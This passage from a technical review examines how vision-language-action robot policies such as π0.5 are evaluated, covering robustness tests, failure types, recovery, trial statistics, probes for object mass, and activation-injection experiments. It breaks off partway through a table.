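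| Condition | π0.5's successes out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Clean | 17 |
| Different starting pose of the arm | 12 |
| Reworded instruction | 5 |
| Different lighting | 4 |
| Sensor noise | 4 |
| Overexposed images | 2 |
| Underexposed images | 2 |
| Different background | 0 |

This pattern is almost the reverse of the LIBERO-Plus results, where a changed starting position hurts π0.5 far more than changed light or background. Chen and colleagues describe extreme sensitivity to initial conditions, but a drop from 17 to 12 could easily be chance. The drops to four or fewer are too large to be chance.

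The two tests differ in too many ways to attribute their different results to the simulator alone. LIBERO-Plus may render milder changes than a real lamp or tablecloth causes, or the small real dataset may have made π0.5 overfit to one bench. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate model for each of four groups of tasks. The sensor noise is hard to interpret because they describe it as errors in depth maps and camera calibration, and π0.5 does not normally take either as input.

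Moving the objects gave a more encouraging result. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) used a two-armed ALOHA robot to wipe a dish, put a sponge in a pot, unzip a bag and fold shorts under constant overhead lighting. The table gives mean success in %.

| Policy | As in training | Objects moved | New objects, also moved |
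|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 72.3 | 66.8 | 58.5 |
| ACT | 48.3 | 17.8 | 5.5 |
| RDT-1B | 13.5 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

π0 loses only 5.5 points when the objects move, whereas in LIBERO-PRO it failed almost every task with moved objects. The likeliest reason is the training data. Zhang and colleagues varied the objects' positions during the demonstrations, while LIBERO's demonstrations keep them nearly fixed. ACT learned from the same varied demonstrations and still lost 30.5 points, so π0's pre-training probably helped as well.

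The low scores of OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B are weaker evidence about those designs, because the team fine-tuned one model of each on all four tasks together but used a separate π0 and ACT model for each task. The trial counts are also uncertain. The paper reports 50 trials per combination, which would give only even percentages, but some of its rates are odd, such as 87% and 29%.

### What goes wrong in a failed attempt

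The most common failure in the bimanual study is a near-miss grasp. The gripper reaches the sponge but closes just beside it, or pinches the bag's fabric instead of the zip. With OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B, the gripper reached roughly the right place about 80% of the time, but then often failed because it was slightly misaligned, by less than a centimetre in the sponge task. This fits the masking results from simulation, where the last correction was also the weak point.

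Other attempts fail when the robot releases the object. The gripper opens too early and the sponge lands on the rim of the pot, or a cube sits slightly askew on another and slides off.

Drift builds up over a longer task, so a run can fail without any single movement being badly wrong. When the robot folds the shorts, the first fold may miss the middle slightly. The cloth then hides part of the view, the next grasp misses the waistband, and the shorts end up crumpled.

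Sometimes the robot does a different task from the one it was given. One policy was told to put the sponge in the pot but began washing the dish, another task that used the sponge. Zhang and colleagues attribute 32% of 180 labelled failures to grasping, 18% to release, 15% to drift and 10% to not following the instruction.

Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, describe two further failure patterns on a low-cost arm with loose joints and imprecise motors. In a repetition loop, the robot keeps making the same unsuccessful movement. In a state mismatch, it continues as if an earlier step had worked, for example by moving its empty gripper to the box after failing to pick up a snack.

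A robot may also fail to start. In simulation, a robot running one of TRI's fine-tuned policies stayed in its initial pose in 89 of 200 attempts to turn a cup upside down. Some of TRI's demonstrations begin with the arm hardly moving, and the TRI LBM Team found that policies trained on them had trouble starting.

### Recovery after an error

Yu and Qiu ran four policies on four tasks: moving a pen, sorting blocks by colour, packing snacks into a box and putting a pen in a holder. Each policy learned each task from 100 demonstrations and attempted it 20 times, for 320 attempts in total. They added no perturbations, so the only disturbance was the arm's own imprecision. They also counted the errors a policy could have recovered from and how often it did.

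| Policy | Successful attempts out of 80 | Chances to recover | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 45 | 26 | 8 (31%) |
| Wall-X | 41 | 39 | 8 (21%) |
| ACT | 27 | 31 | 2 (6%) |
| SmolVLA | 26 | 31 | 1 (3%) |

In total, the policies recovered 19 times out of 127, or 15%. π0.5 and Wall-X, another VLA, clearly recovered more often than the other two policies, but the difference between π0.5 and Wall-X could be due to chance. Eleven of the 19 recoveries happened during snack packing, and only one happened during block sorting, out of 39 opportunities.

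The recovery rate depends on what counts as a chance to recover. The paper reports 181 failed attempts but only 127 chances, which means many failures did not qualify, and it gives no rule for excluding them. If every failed attempt counted as one missed chance and every recovery led to a success, the rate would be about 10%.

Either figure is closer to the worst case for imitation learning, no recovery at all, than to immediate recovery.

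### What failure stages can show

If the task is to close a laptop, a success rate counts a robot that never touches it and one that almost closes it as equal failures. To distinguish these cases, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divided tasks into ordered steps and recorded the first step that each failed attempt did not complete. Every policy learned from the same 100 demonstrations per task and then had 25 attempts.

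In the laptop task, a VLA called G0.5 touched the lid and began lowering it in all 25 attempts but got it halfway down only once. Another VLA, MolmoAct2, got the lid nearly closed in 24 attempts but finished closing it in only seven. π0.5 got it nearly closed every time and finished in 17.

These counts show an engineer which stage of a task to investigate. G0.5 has trouble continuing after first contact, while MolmoAct2 has trouble with the last part of the motion. Partial progress can also distinguish policies that never succeed. On a humanoid robot, all five VLAs failed every attempt at five tasks, but they completed between 13.3% and 23.2% of the steps on average.

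The counts do not show why an attempt stopped. MolmoAct2 might fail to close a lid fully because an almost closed lid looks closed, because its demonstrations end with a very light push, or because the arm presses too weakly. All three would leave the same record. An early error can also go unnoticed at first. A slightly crooked grasp on a pen, for example, causes no trouble until the pen has to go into its holder.

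To find the cause of a failure, a researcher has to change one suspected factor and repeat the attempt. PhyDEX's test with identical-looking cubes is an example on a real robot, although the light cube differed in both weight and grip.

The bimanual study's breakdown of failures mixes the stage at which a run failed with the cause. It lists grasping errors at 32% and perception errors at 9%, treating the two as mutually exclusive. But Zhang and colleagues trace many grasping errors to a mistaken estimate of where the object is, so the 9% does not measure how often perception is at fault.

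### How much the labels depend on the annotator

People can agree fairly well on what happened in a robot's attempt. TRI's evaluators answered yes-or-no questions about each attempt, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. A separate group rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 attempts. The two groups disagreed on success in 2.31% of cases and on the individual questions in 6.25%.

Neither of the two studies that classify failures by type reports a comparable figure. Yu and Qiu write that each failed attempt received one primary label, but their counts show several labels per attempt. "Grasp instability" and "repetition loop" each apply to 171 of the 181 failures, so they barely distinguish one failure from another. They conclude that unstable execution is the dominant problem, but the labels do not establish that the instability came first, because a robot that has misjudged the scene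 may also grasp badly and try again.

Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by labelling the earliest error that led to each failure and having annotators cross-check the categories, though they acknowledge that many scenes are hard to assign to a single cause. They say they reviewed all unsuccessful attempts, but their success rates imply more than 2,000 real-robot failures, and the breakdown covers only 180. Without knowing how they chose these, readers can treat the order of the categories as a rough guide but can't rely on the exact shares.

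Automatic scoring doesn't need an observer, but people still decide what counts as success. *RADAR* counts a trial as a success if the overlap passes a threshold that its designers set for each task. The criterion also matters in the laptop task, where most of MolmoAct2's failures would become successes if a nearly closed lid were enough.

### What 20 trials can decide

Suppose a policy succeeds in 14 of 20 trials. Its observed rate is 70%, but another 20 trials could easily give 11 or 17 successes. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is

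[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n the number of trials and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.7 and n = 20, it runs from about 48% to 85%. With 35 successes in 50 trials, the rate is the same and the interval narrows to between 56% and 81%.

The difference between 14 successes in 20 trials and a second policy's ten is well within chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 70% and 50%, a researcher needs roughly 90 trials of each policy. Most of the real-robot comparisons above have between 20 and 50 trials per condition.

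Many of the rankings are therefore undecided. In Yu and Qiu's pen-holder task, Wall-X succeeded in 16 of 20 trials and π0.5 in 13, which does not establish that Wall-X is better. Over all four tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 45 of 80 trials and ACT in 27, a difference that is much harder to attribute to chance. *RADAR* reports no successes in 32 trials with a changed background, but the true success rate could still be as high as 11%.

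The formula assumes independent trials. If a camera slips in the morning, it may affect every trial until someone notices, and the real uncertainty will be larger than the interval. The interval also describes only one trained copy of a policy. The TRI LBM Team notes that its intervals leave out the randomness of training, so a second copy trained on the same data might score differently.

### Larger and blinded evaluations

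TRI's study is the most carefully controlled of the real-robot tests here. Evaluators ran 1,800 trials, 50 per policy for each task and condition, without knowing which policy was in control. For each starting arrangement, they ran every policy once in random order and used an overlaid camera image to put the objects back in the same places.

The team compared policies trained from scratch on one task with policies pre-trained on about 1,700 hours of varied robot data and then fine-tuned. In simulation, the pre-trained policies had a statistically clear advantage on three of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions, and on ten of 16 when the lighting, textures and camera changed. This is good evidence that pre-training on varied data helps most when conditions change.

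Pre-training also helped on the real robot when the TRI LBM Team combined the results for all familiar tasks. The advantage was clear in two of three comparisons under normal conditions and in two of five with a different robot station or with new objects and clutter. The real trials support a general benefit, but not the growth in that benefit seen in simulation. The team also chose changes that were easy to set up and avoided those likely to make many starting arrangements fail, so the study provides little evidence about severe changes.

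Two other projects give up some of this control to gain variety. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators choose their own tasks and surroundings, run two policies without knowing which is which, and record the one they prefer. The project collected more than 600 such comparisons of seven policies, all on one type of Franka set-up.

Nguyen and colleagues expanded the approach to 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. They tested five VLAs and three general-purpose AI models, none trained for the specific tasks. No system succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts in any of six task categories. Across all systems, the success rate fell from 30.7% on the tasks that people rated easiest to 0.4% on the hardest.

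Such low rates show that current policies are far from reliable in unfamiliar places, but not which changes cause the failures, because the light, objects, camera and task all vary from site to site. The project's rankings are also more consistent for some robots than for others. When the team split the sites into two random halves, the halves agreed on the order of about 85% of model pairs for the Franka and a two-armed robot, but only 59% for the SO-101, where chance would give 50%.

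Outsiders can check some of these results more easily than others. Nguyen and colleagues link to their code, models and data, so a laboratory with the same robot could repeat their fine-tuning tests. Yu and Qiu have released their 400 demonstrations, and *RoboArena* has opened its network to other groups. An outsider would need TRI's policies and a matching robot station to repeat its real-robot trials.

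When a developer tests its own closed policy, readers can judge the test's design from the published protocol but cannot confirm the scores. Confirming them does not always require access to the weights. *RoboColosseum* tested its three general-purpose models blind against open VLAs, even though those three are available only through their developers' servers. A robot company could allow the same kind of test by letting outside evaluators send camera images to its policy and run the returned commands on their own arm.

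## Do policies represent an object's mass and friction, and do they act on them?

The activations of current policies contain some information about how heavy or fragile an object usually is, though less than they contain about its price. In a controlled simulation test, most policies lifted full containers with practically the same commands as nearly weightless ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems that policies don't act on mass, because the added weight had little effect on success and nothing in training favored lifting heavy objects differently.

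Both findings come from *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026), which examines whether a policy's activations represent physical properties and then whether they affect its motion.

### How to read a property from activations

Xu examined seven VLAs: π0, π0.5, π0-FAST, OpenVLA, SmolVLA, GR00T N1.7 and VLA-JEPA, which also learns to predict how the scene will develop. The study covers twelve object properties. Five are physical (mass, fragility, deformability, friction and size), and the others are category, material, colour, price, usual location, whether people associate the object with a sound, and whether it is disposable.

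The language model GPT-4.1 labelled the objects from their names. For a property that can be ranked, such as mass, it compared every pair of objects, and a statistical model turned the results into one score per object. The objects come from two collections of real-robot recordings, 200 from OXE and 88 from DROID. Each VLA received camera images from early in a recording and an instruction to pick up the object. At each layer, Xu averaged the activations separately for the object's name, each camera image and the action.

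A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from these numbers. To compare the mass of objects i and j, with averaged activations xᵢ and xⱼ, it computes

w · (xᵢ − xⱼ) + b

and predicts that i is heavier if the result is positive. Training adjusts only w and b, while the VLA stays frozen. Guessing would be right half the time, so chance is 0.5. For a property with K classes, such as material, the probe computes one score per class and picks the highest, and chance is 1/K.

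Each object has so many activations that a probe could memorise the answers. Xu therefore held out 20% of the objects and tested the probes only on those. Accuracy above chance then means that what the probe learned applies to objects outside its training set.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests whether a property organises the activations as a whole. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the method as characterising a brain or model by the distances between its responses to different stimuli. Xu measured the distance between the activations for every pair of objects and correlated it with their difference in the property. The score is close to 1 if objects that are similar in the property have similar activations, and close to 0 if the property is unrelated to the distances.

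A probe can read a property accurately from a policy's activations even if that property has little effect on the distances between them. Suppose a policy represents each object with two activations, one for its kind (0 for fruit, 10 for kitchenware) and one for its mass (0 for light, 1 for heavy). A probe can read mass perfectly from the second activation. But a light apple is 1 unit from a heavy melon and 10 units from a light mug, so the distances between objects depend almost entirely on kind.

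### What the probes found

Averaged over the models, probes predicted all twelve properties better than chance from every part of the input and from the action. The object's name gave the best predictions for ten of them. Xu reports that probes using the name exceeded chance accuracy by 0.41 for category, 0.37 for material, 0.31 for sound, 0.30 for price, and 0.19 for both mass and fragility.

Scores above chance for category and material are not directly comparable with those for mass, because the maximum depends on the number of classes. A perfect probe would score 0.5 above chance for mass, but 0.9 for a property with ten classes. The mass probe reached 38% of its maximum, and the material probe would have reached about 41% if material had ten classes. Sound and price are fairer comparisons because their probes also choose between two objects. The probes ranked 81% of pairs correctly for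 sound and 80% for price, but only 69% for mass.

Some of that gap may come from the labels. In Xu's checks, GPT-4.1's labels matched human ratings of sound in 96% of pairs, but matched measured weights in only about 84%. Even if the activations encoded every true weight, predictions based on those weights would not match about a sixth of the mass labels. Friction had no human reference labels, so the friction results depend on unchecked GPT-4.1 labels.

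Large household objects tend to be heavy, so a probe could predict mass well above chance from size alone. Testing the probe on objects of similar size but different mass would show whether it does.

Physical properties did not rank first in the RSA results either. Location (0.29) and material (0.28) best matched the distances between object names, while no physical property scored above 0.21. For the images and the action, price scored highest, followed by deformability. Price itself can hardly matter to a robot, so it probably reflects some visible difference between objects. Fragility scored zero or below for the images and the action, although probes could decode it from both.

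### What robot training changed

Xu also ran the vision-language models that the seven VLAs are built on. After robot training, eleven of the twelve properties were harder to read from the object's name. Scores fell by 0.10 for fragility, 0.08 for mass and 0.07 for deformability, three of the four largest drops.

However, mass became easier to read from the camera image by 0.08, the largest gain of any property and well above the average of 0.02. The paper's abstract mentions only the loss in language, but the gain matters at least as much for a robot that has to judge weight by sight. Both changes are uncertain because the held-out sets are small, with 40 objects in OXE and, judging by the number of pairs, 15 in DROID. Three of the seven VLAs also share a base model.

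The base models ranked about 77% of pairs correctly by mass from the objects' names alone. Text can teach a model that pans are usually heavier than sponges. *Position* (Chen, Manchester and Chen, 2026) argues that training on static images and text cannot teach a model about mass or friction, because these data never show what happens when somebody pushes or lifts the object. This is not true of the usual weights of familiar objects, but it is true of a particular closed carton, whose weight neither its name nor its picture reveals.

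Further training on LIBERO did not make physical properties more prominent. Xu measured this only with RSA, because LIBERO has too few suitable objects for reliable probes. In the image activations, the scores for physical properties fell by 0.03 to 0.04 on average, but with 13 objects, changes this small are weak evidence of a real decline.

### Information that is present and information that is used

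A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that language models can encode properties their task does not require, even when those properties vary at random in the training data.

A model can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing certain activations changed the model's answer, although probes could read little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count well from activations that no longer affected the answer. Low probe scores for mass therefore don't prove that a policy ignores mass.

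Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, distinguish three levels of evidence.

| Level | Test |
|---|---|
| Weak decodability | A probe reads the property from ordinary inputs |
| Strong decodability | The same probe responds correctly when a change to the input changes the property |
| Steerability | Changing the activations along the probe's direction makes the policy act as if the property had changed |

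Bhardwaj and colleagues applied these tests to task progress, the share of an attempt that remains, in π0.5. A probe on the first layer predicted it very well (R² = 0.95), but the probe's output barely changed when the instruction named a different object. A probe trained on such swapped instructions did respond, but its R² was much lower, at 0.33. They then shifted the first layer's activations as if the robot were 20% further along. The shift had disappeared by the next layer, and the policy's commands did not become those of a later point in the task. This shows that the policy does not use that direction in that layer, though it may track progress in some other way.

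By this standard, Xu's probes establish only weak decodability. Robot training made task progress easier to decode than in the base model, but made mass harder to decode from the object's name.

Even information that probes can read may have little influence on behaviour. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, asked policies for a different object in an otherwise unchanged scene from LIBERO's Object suite. Probes accurately recovered the requested object from the activations, yet π0.5 went for the original object in 86.5% of runs and for the requested one in 13.0%. On a real robot, the figures were 80.8% and 10.8%. Making mass easier to read from a policy's activations may therefore not be enough to change how the policy lifts objects.

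### A full carton of milk

To test whether policies use mass, Xu filled containers in LIBERO and compared how six of the VLAs, all fine-tuned on LIBERO, lifted them. The test did not include GR00T. The simulator gives every object a density of 100 kg per cubic metre, a tenth that of water, so the 31.7 g milk carton has a volume of 317 cubic centimetres. Filling 85% of that with milk at 1.03 g per cubic centimetre adds about 277 g, which brings the carton to 308.9 g.

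In each condition, the robot had to put a sealed carton in a basket. The carton looks the same full or empty, so only the instruction could give the policy information about the extra weight.

| Condition | Name in the instruction | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "the milk" | 31.7 g |
| Reworded | "the carton of milk" | 31.7 g |
| Empty | "the empty carton of milk" | 31.7 g |
| Full | "the full carton of milk" | 308.9 g |

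The two middle conditions show the effect of the new wording without added weight. Thirteen tasks with sealed containers used this design. In ten more, the instruction stayed the same, but the simulator showed coffee or soup in a mug or bowl and added its weight. Each policy ran every task 20 times per condition.

Full sealed containers lowered every policy's success rate. SmolVLA's fell the most, from 71% to 12%, followed by OpenVLA's, from 81% to 49%. Most of this loss came from the wording, since no policy did more than 8 points worse with a full container than with one called "empty". SmolVLA must therefore have dropped to 20% or less when only the wording changed. π0.5 and VLA-JEPA stayed within 5 points of their original rates in every condition.

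With visible contents and extra weight, the success rate of π0-FAST fell from 93% to 74% and that of π0.5 from 90% to 77%. Xu did not test visible contents without the extra weight, so either the new appearance or the weight could have caused these losses.

### Comparing the lifts

A policy can succeed with a heavy carton because it adjusts its lift or because its usual lift still works. Xu therefore compared the ten commands that follow the closing of the gripper, or half a second of motion. The distance d between two runs is the root mean square difference between their commands. The ratio R compares the distance between conditions with the variation within them:

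R = d(original, changed) / ½[d(original, original) + d(changed, changed)]

Each d is an average over pairs of runs. For example, if runs under the same condition differ by 0.20 on average and runs under different conditions by 0.28, R is 1.4. An R of 1 means the change made no more difference than repeating the task. The table gives R for vertical movement.

| Policy | Reworded | Empty | Full | Visibly full |
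|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| π0.5 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| π0-FAST | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.33 |
| SmolVLA | 1.40 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 0.98 |
| VLA-JEPA | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| OpenVLA | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.03 |

SmolVLA lifted more slowly whenever the wording changed. Its commanded lift fell by 9.2 mm per step with the word "full" and by 9.3 mm with "empty". A policy that responded to the meaning of the words would slow down less for an empty container than for a full one.

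π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA lifted visibly full containers faster, by 7.3 and 2.7 mm per step. They did so in all ten tasks, though these tasks involve only two types of mug and a bowl. People usually lift heavier objects more slowly, so Xu concludes that the policies were reacting to the sight of the contents and not to their weight.

A policy could make a small, consistent adjustment and still have an R near 1. If commands vary across runs with standard deviation σ in both conditions, and the average command shifts by δ between them, R is roughly √(1 + δ²/2σ²). A shift of 0.45σ in every task would give an R of only about 1.05. Comparing average lifting speeds for all six policies would be a more sensitive test, but the paper reports these speeds only for the three exceptions.

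### Did the policies have a reason to adapt?

Chen and colleagues propose that a test of physical ability should keep the task's meaning fixed and change a property such as mass so that success requires different actions. The milk-carton test does not clearly require different actions. Success was at most 8 points lower with a full container than with an "empty" one, so the usual lift mostly still worked. This fits *RoboAda*'s pilot test, where 20 times the normal mass left success unchanged.

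Training gave the policies no reason to adapt either. Every object in LIBERO has the same density, so mass never varied independently of size. The containers weighed only 5 to 68 g, so the people who recorded the demonstrations could lift them all the same way. A policy that perfectly imitated those demonstrations would also lift them all the same way.

Human lifting is also an imperfect standard for these robots. *Effects of material properties and object orientation on precision grip kinematics* reports that, among dowels weighing 20 to 410 g, people took longer to lift the heavier ones, mainly because they took more time after touching them. But Kopnarski, Rudisch and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unveiling the invisible* that people who know an object's weight also adjust their grip in advance.

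A handover experiment shows how much people rely on cues to match their grip force to an object's weight. Pairs of people handed each other objects of 400, 700 and 1,000 g that gave no visible sign of their weight. The givers' grip force rose at almost the same peak rate for all three objects, at 104, 103 and 106 newtons per second. The receivers, who had watched the giver lift the object, increased their grip force faster for heavier objects. A LIBERO policy cannot adjust its grip force this way because it can only command the gripper to open or close.

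Commanding a faster lift may be a sensible way for this robot to handle a heavy object. According to *robosuite* (2020), which documents the simulation software behind LIBERO, the controller bases its force on the gap between the hand's actual and desired positions, so commanding a larger movement generally makes the arm pull harder.

π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA might also have been correcting for an arm that lagged under the load. Xu excluded this for π0, π0.5 and SmolVLA by using only commands planned before the lift, but describes no such precaution for the other models. Lag is not a very likely explanation, though, because π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA did not speed up with the heavy sealed containers. Running the visible-contents test at the original weight would settle the question.

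Xu's narrower claims are well supported. Probes predict mass less accurately than sound or price, though the labels may explain part of the difference. SmolVLA clearly responds to the wording rather than the weight it implies. None of the six LIBERO policies adjusts its lift to the mass of containers described as full, except perhaps by amounts too small for R to detect.

The broader conclusion, that physical properties are not connected to how VLAs generate motion, goes beyond the evidence. The probes examined the pre-trained models, while the lifting test used versions fine-tuned on LIBERO. Xu did not change activations to see whether the motion changed too. The lifting test covered only mass, so whether policies act on friction, fragility or deformability remains open.

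### Evidence that policies anticipate motion

Xu's paper is too recent for published replications, but two other studies give a more favourable picture of how VLAs represent physics. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover how the scene changes from one moment to the next. They conclude that OpenVLA contains an internal model of the world, because the probes did better on its activations than on the baseline image embeddings.

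Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* whether a probe can predict a future quantity, such as an object's height, from the current activations and a planned series of commands. They prove that suitable representations exist for a broad class of physical systems, but not that trained VLAs have them, so they also test OpenVLA-OFT. In that model, linear methods for predicting and steering such quantities were competitive with more flexible nonlinear ones.

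These results are compatible with Xu's. If all objects of a given size weigh the same, a network can predict how they will move without representing mass separately. Repeating the prediction tests with objects that look identical but differ in weight would show whether the network had learned more than how size relates to motion.

Such a test would also have to let the policy find out the weight. *Gated Memory Policy* (2026), for example, tests a policy that remembers its earlier attempts. In one task, the robot gets six tries at pushing a cube with unknown friction to a target. In another, it flings a cloth weighing between 0.1 and 2 kg up to five times. Touch can provide the same information within a single attempt. *VTLA-RL* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains policies with tactile sensors to adjust their grip to changing loads.

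## What inside a policy ties its motion to a position?

In π0.5, the last layers of the action expert determine where the hand goes. Overwriting their activations with ones recorded during another task makes the arm perform that task's movements, even if the object it should grasp has since moved. Grant, Zhao and Wang (*Not All Features Are Created Equal*, 2026) believe this explains why policies miss displaced objects in LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus. Their experiments don't establish that, because overwriting would send the arm to the old position even if the policy located objects correctly.

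Grant and colleagues tested three models in the first version of the paper, which appeared in March 2026, and Grant gave a talk on the work at an ICLR workshop in April. The current version covers five VLAs and the small policy ACT in more than 420,000 rollouts, along with trials on a real arm.

### Replaying one task inside another

Activation injection overwrites a policy's activations in one rollout with those recorded in another. For π0.5, it takes four steps.

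1. The policy performs task A. Each time the network computes an action chunk, software saves the outputs of layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, the last two of its 18 layers (counting starts at 0).
2. The policy starts task B, with B's scene and B's instruction.
3. The live images and the instruction pass through the backbone and the earlier expert layers as usual. The software then replaces the outputs of the last two layers with those it saved at the same point in task A.
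4. The arm executes the resulting commands, and the software repeats the replacement every time the network runs.

If the injected activations encode the task as a concept, such as grasping the bowl, the arm should go to the bowl's location in scene B. If they encode coordinates, the arm should follow the path from task A, regardless of what is there now.

The predictions differ only if the object from task A is in a different place in scene B. In LIBERO's Goal suite, all ten tasks share one scene and the objects hardly move between attempts, so both predictions give nearly the same path. Grant and colleagues report 1,614 injected π0.5 rollouts on that suite, apparently out of the 1,968 behind their main result. About four-fifths of the rollouts therefore can't distinguish a concept from a set of coordinates.

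### The override rate

To decide whose movements the arm made, Grant and colleagues compare the commands u of the injected run with the commands a of the recorded task A and the commands b of an ordinary run of task B:

Δ = cos(u, a) − cos(u, b)

The cosine is 1 if two series of commands point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. A run counts as task A if Δ is above 0.05, as task B if it is below −0.05, and as a near-tie otherwise. The override rate is the share of runs that count as task A, excluding near-ties. In one π0.5 experiment, the average cosines were 0.551 with A and 0.147 with B, so Δ was about 0.40.

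The last column below includes near-ties by counting every run with Δ above zero as A and dividing by all runs.

| Policy | Rollouts with saved paths | Override rate (%) | Near-ties (%) | Rate including near-ties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6 | 0.3 | 99.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4 | 20.9 | 77.9 |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1 | 0 | 52.1 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 180 | 57.0 | 5.6 | 6.7 (different measure) |

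Excluding near-ties does not change the rate for π0.5 but raises it by 18.5 points for OpenVLA-OFT. About 226 of OpenVLA-OFT's rollouts were near-ties, and the percentages imply that only about 18 of those leaned towards task A. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT still completed task B in 19.7% of the injected rollouts.

Near-ties cannot explain GR00T's drop from 57.0% to 6.7% (12 of 180 rollouts), because removing them all would raise the lower figure only to about 7%. The main cause is probably the change of measure. The 57.0% presumably comes from comparing commands, which also include rotation and the gripper, while the 6.7% comes from comparing how the hand actually moved. The two figures may also cover different numbers of rollouts. Judged by the hand's movement, GR00T mostly carried on with task B.

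For X-VLA, the fifth model, the rate including near-ties is 52.8% when measured by hand movement and 39.5% when measured by commands. Grant and colleagues advise comparing models only on the same measure.

SmolVLA's result is also hard to compare with the others because the team replaced only what one part of each layer adds to the layer's output, so the rest of the live signal still got through. The model's code made it impractical to overwrite the whole output. In MetaWorld, another simulated test suite, SmolVLA mostly continued with task B under injection, and only 12.4% of rollouts switched to task A.

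### Random activations of the same size

Any large disturbance might make a policy fall back on some familiar movement. To test this, the team replaced π0.5's activations with random vectors of the same length as the injected ones. In 50 rollouts, 22% counted as task A, 42% as task B and 36% as near-ties, and none succeeded. Including near-ties, the override rate was 50%, and it was 45.5% in a repeat with 200 rollouts.

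An arm that moves at random is as likely to lean towards task A as towards task B, so its expected rate is about 50%. π0.5's 99.6% is far above that, so the redirection comes from the content of the recorded activations. SmolVLA's 52.1% is not distinguishable from 50%. Without injection, π0.5 leans towards task A in at most a few percent of rollouts, so a rate near 50% can mean that injection disturbed the policy without redirecting it.

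Grant and colleagues also measured how far the injected activations are from π0.5's normal activations. At layer 16, the average distance was 46.9, compared with 18.0 for ordinary samples. The random vectors are at least as far away but don't produce task A, which is good evidence that distance alone doesn't cause the behavior.

### How closely the arm follows the recorded path

The override rate measures direction, not whether the arm traces the same path. For 338 π0.5 rollouts, the team also compared whole paths with dynamic time warping, which can match paths traced at different speeds. The injected path was closer to task A's in 87.0% of these rollouts, compared with 98.5% by the cosine measure. On the long suite, the path was closer to A's in only 11 of 24 rollouts. Grant and colleagues attribute this to injected rollouts that end early, which makes them look more like the shorter task.

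A stricter check is to shuffle the order of the recorded activations. A policy given task A's activations in random order should not be able to perform task A, but 87.0% of such rollouts still counted as task A in one experiment, and 70% to 83% did in others. If most of task A's commands move the hand left, a shuffled version also moves it left on average, which may be enough for a high score. The measure therefore does not fully support the claim that π0.5 executes task A's trajectory in 99.6% of episodes.

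Partial injection shows how the redirection builds up. The team mixed live and recorded activations in different proportions, with 35 rollouts for each.

| Share of recorded activations | Rollouts classed as A | Task B completed | Mean cosine with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 34 | 0.360 |
| 25% | 4 | 19 | 0.475 |
| 50% | 34 | 3 | 0.705 |
| 75% | 35 | 5 | 0.604 |
| 100% | 35 | 4 | 0.551 |

Oddly, the commands resemble task A most closely at 50%. Flow matching offers a likely explanation, because each run starts from its own random noise ε. Overwriting the last layers fixes the steps from noise to action to the recorded ones, which add up to a_A − ε_A. If run B starts from different noise ε_B, the result is

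ε_B + (a_A − ε_A) = a_A + (ε_B − ε_A).

The arm then receives task A's commands plus the difference between two random draws. In a check with two draws, this error was 2.18 and 3.73, two to four times the size of the action (1.03). At 50%, the live half of the activations can presumably remove some of the noise.

All the simulated π0.5 injections contain this error. The override rate still holds because noise lowers both cosines and usually leaves the cosine with A larger. When the team used the same starting noise as in the recording, the policy reproduced the recorded action exactly.

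### The trials on a real arm

For the hardware trials, Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on a UR10e, an industrial arm from Universal Robots, with 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. Without injection, the model succeeded in 160 of 210 attempts. They then took two of the tasks and injected activations from each into the other, this time with matching noise.

The arm performed the injected task in all 26 runs in one direction and in 18 of 26 in the other. In the remaining eight, the arm also began by reaching for the injected task's target, but the gripper failed to grasp a soft plush toy and the arm then turned elsewhere. The arm hardly ever performed the injected task with no injection or with random vectors.

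In a second test, they moved the injected task's object by 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the recorded position and closed its gripper there, even if the spot was empty. If another block was there, the arm picked it up, and when two blocks had swapped places, it stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. A shift of about a centimetre was enough to make a grasp fail.

Unlike the Goal suite, this test separates the two predictions, and the arm followed the coordinates. But when Grant and colleagues ran the policy without injection and gave it the instruction for the displaced object, the arm reached for the object in its new place. The fixed position therefore came from the injected recording, and this version of π0.5 could use its cameras to find an object that had moved.

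### What selects the task

Grant and colleagues also ran the policies with an empty prompt. The table gives success in %.

| Suite | π0.5, normal | π0.5, empty prompt | X-VLA, normal | X-VLA, empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
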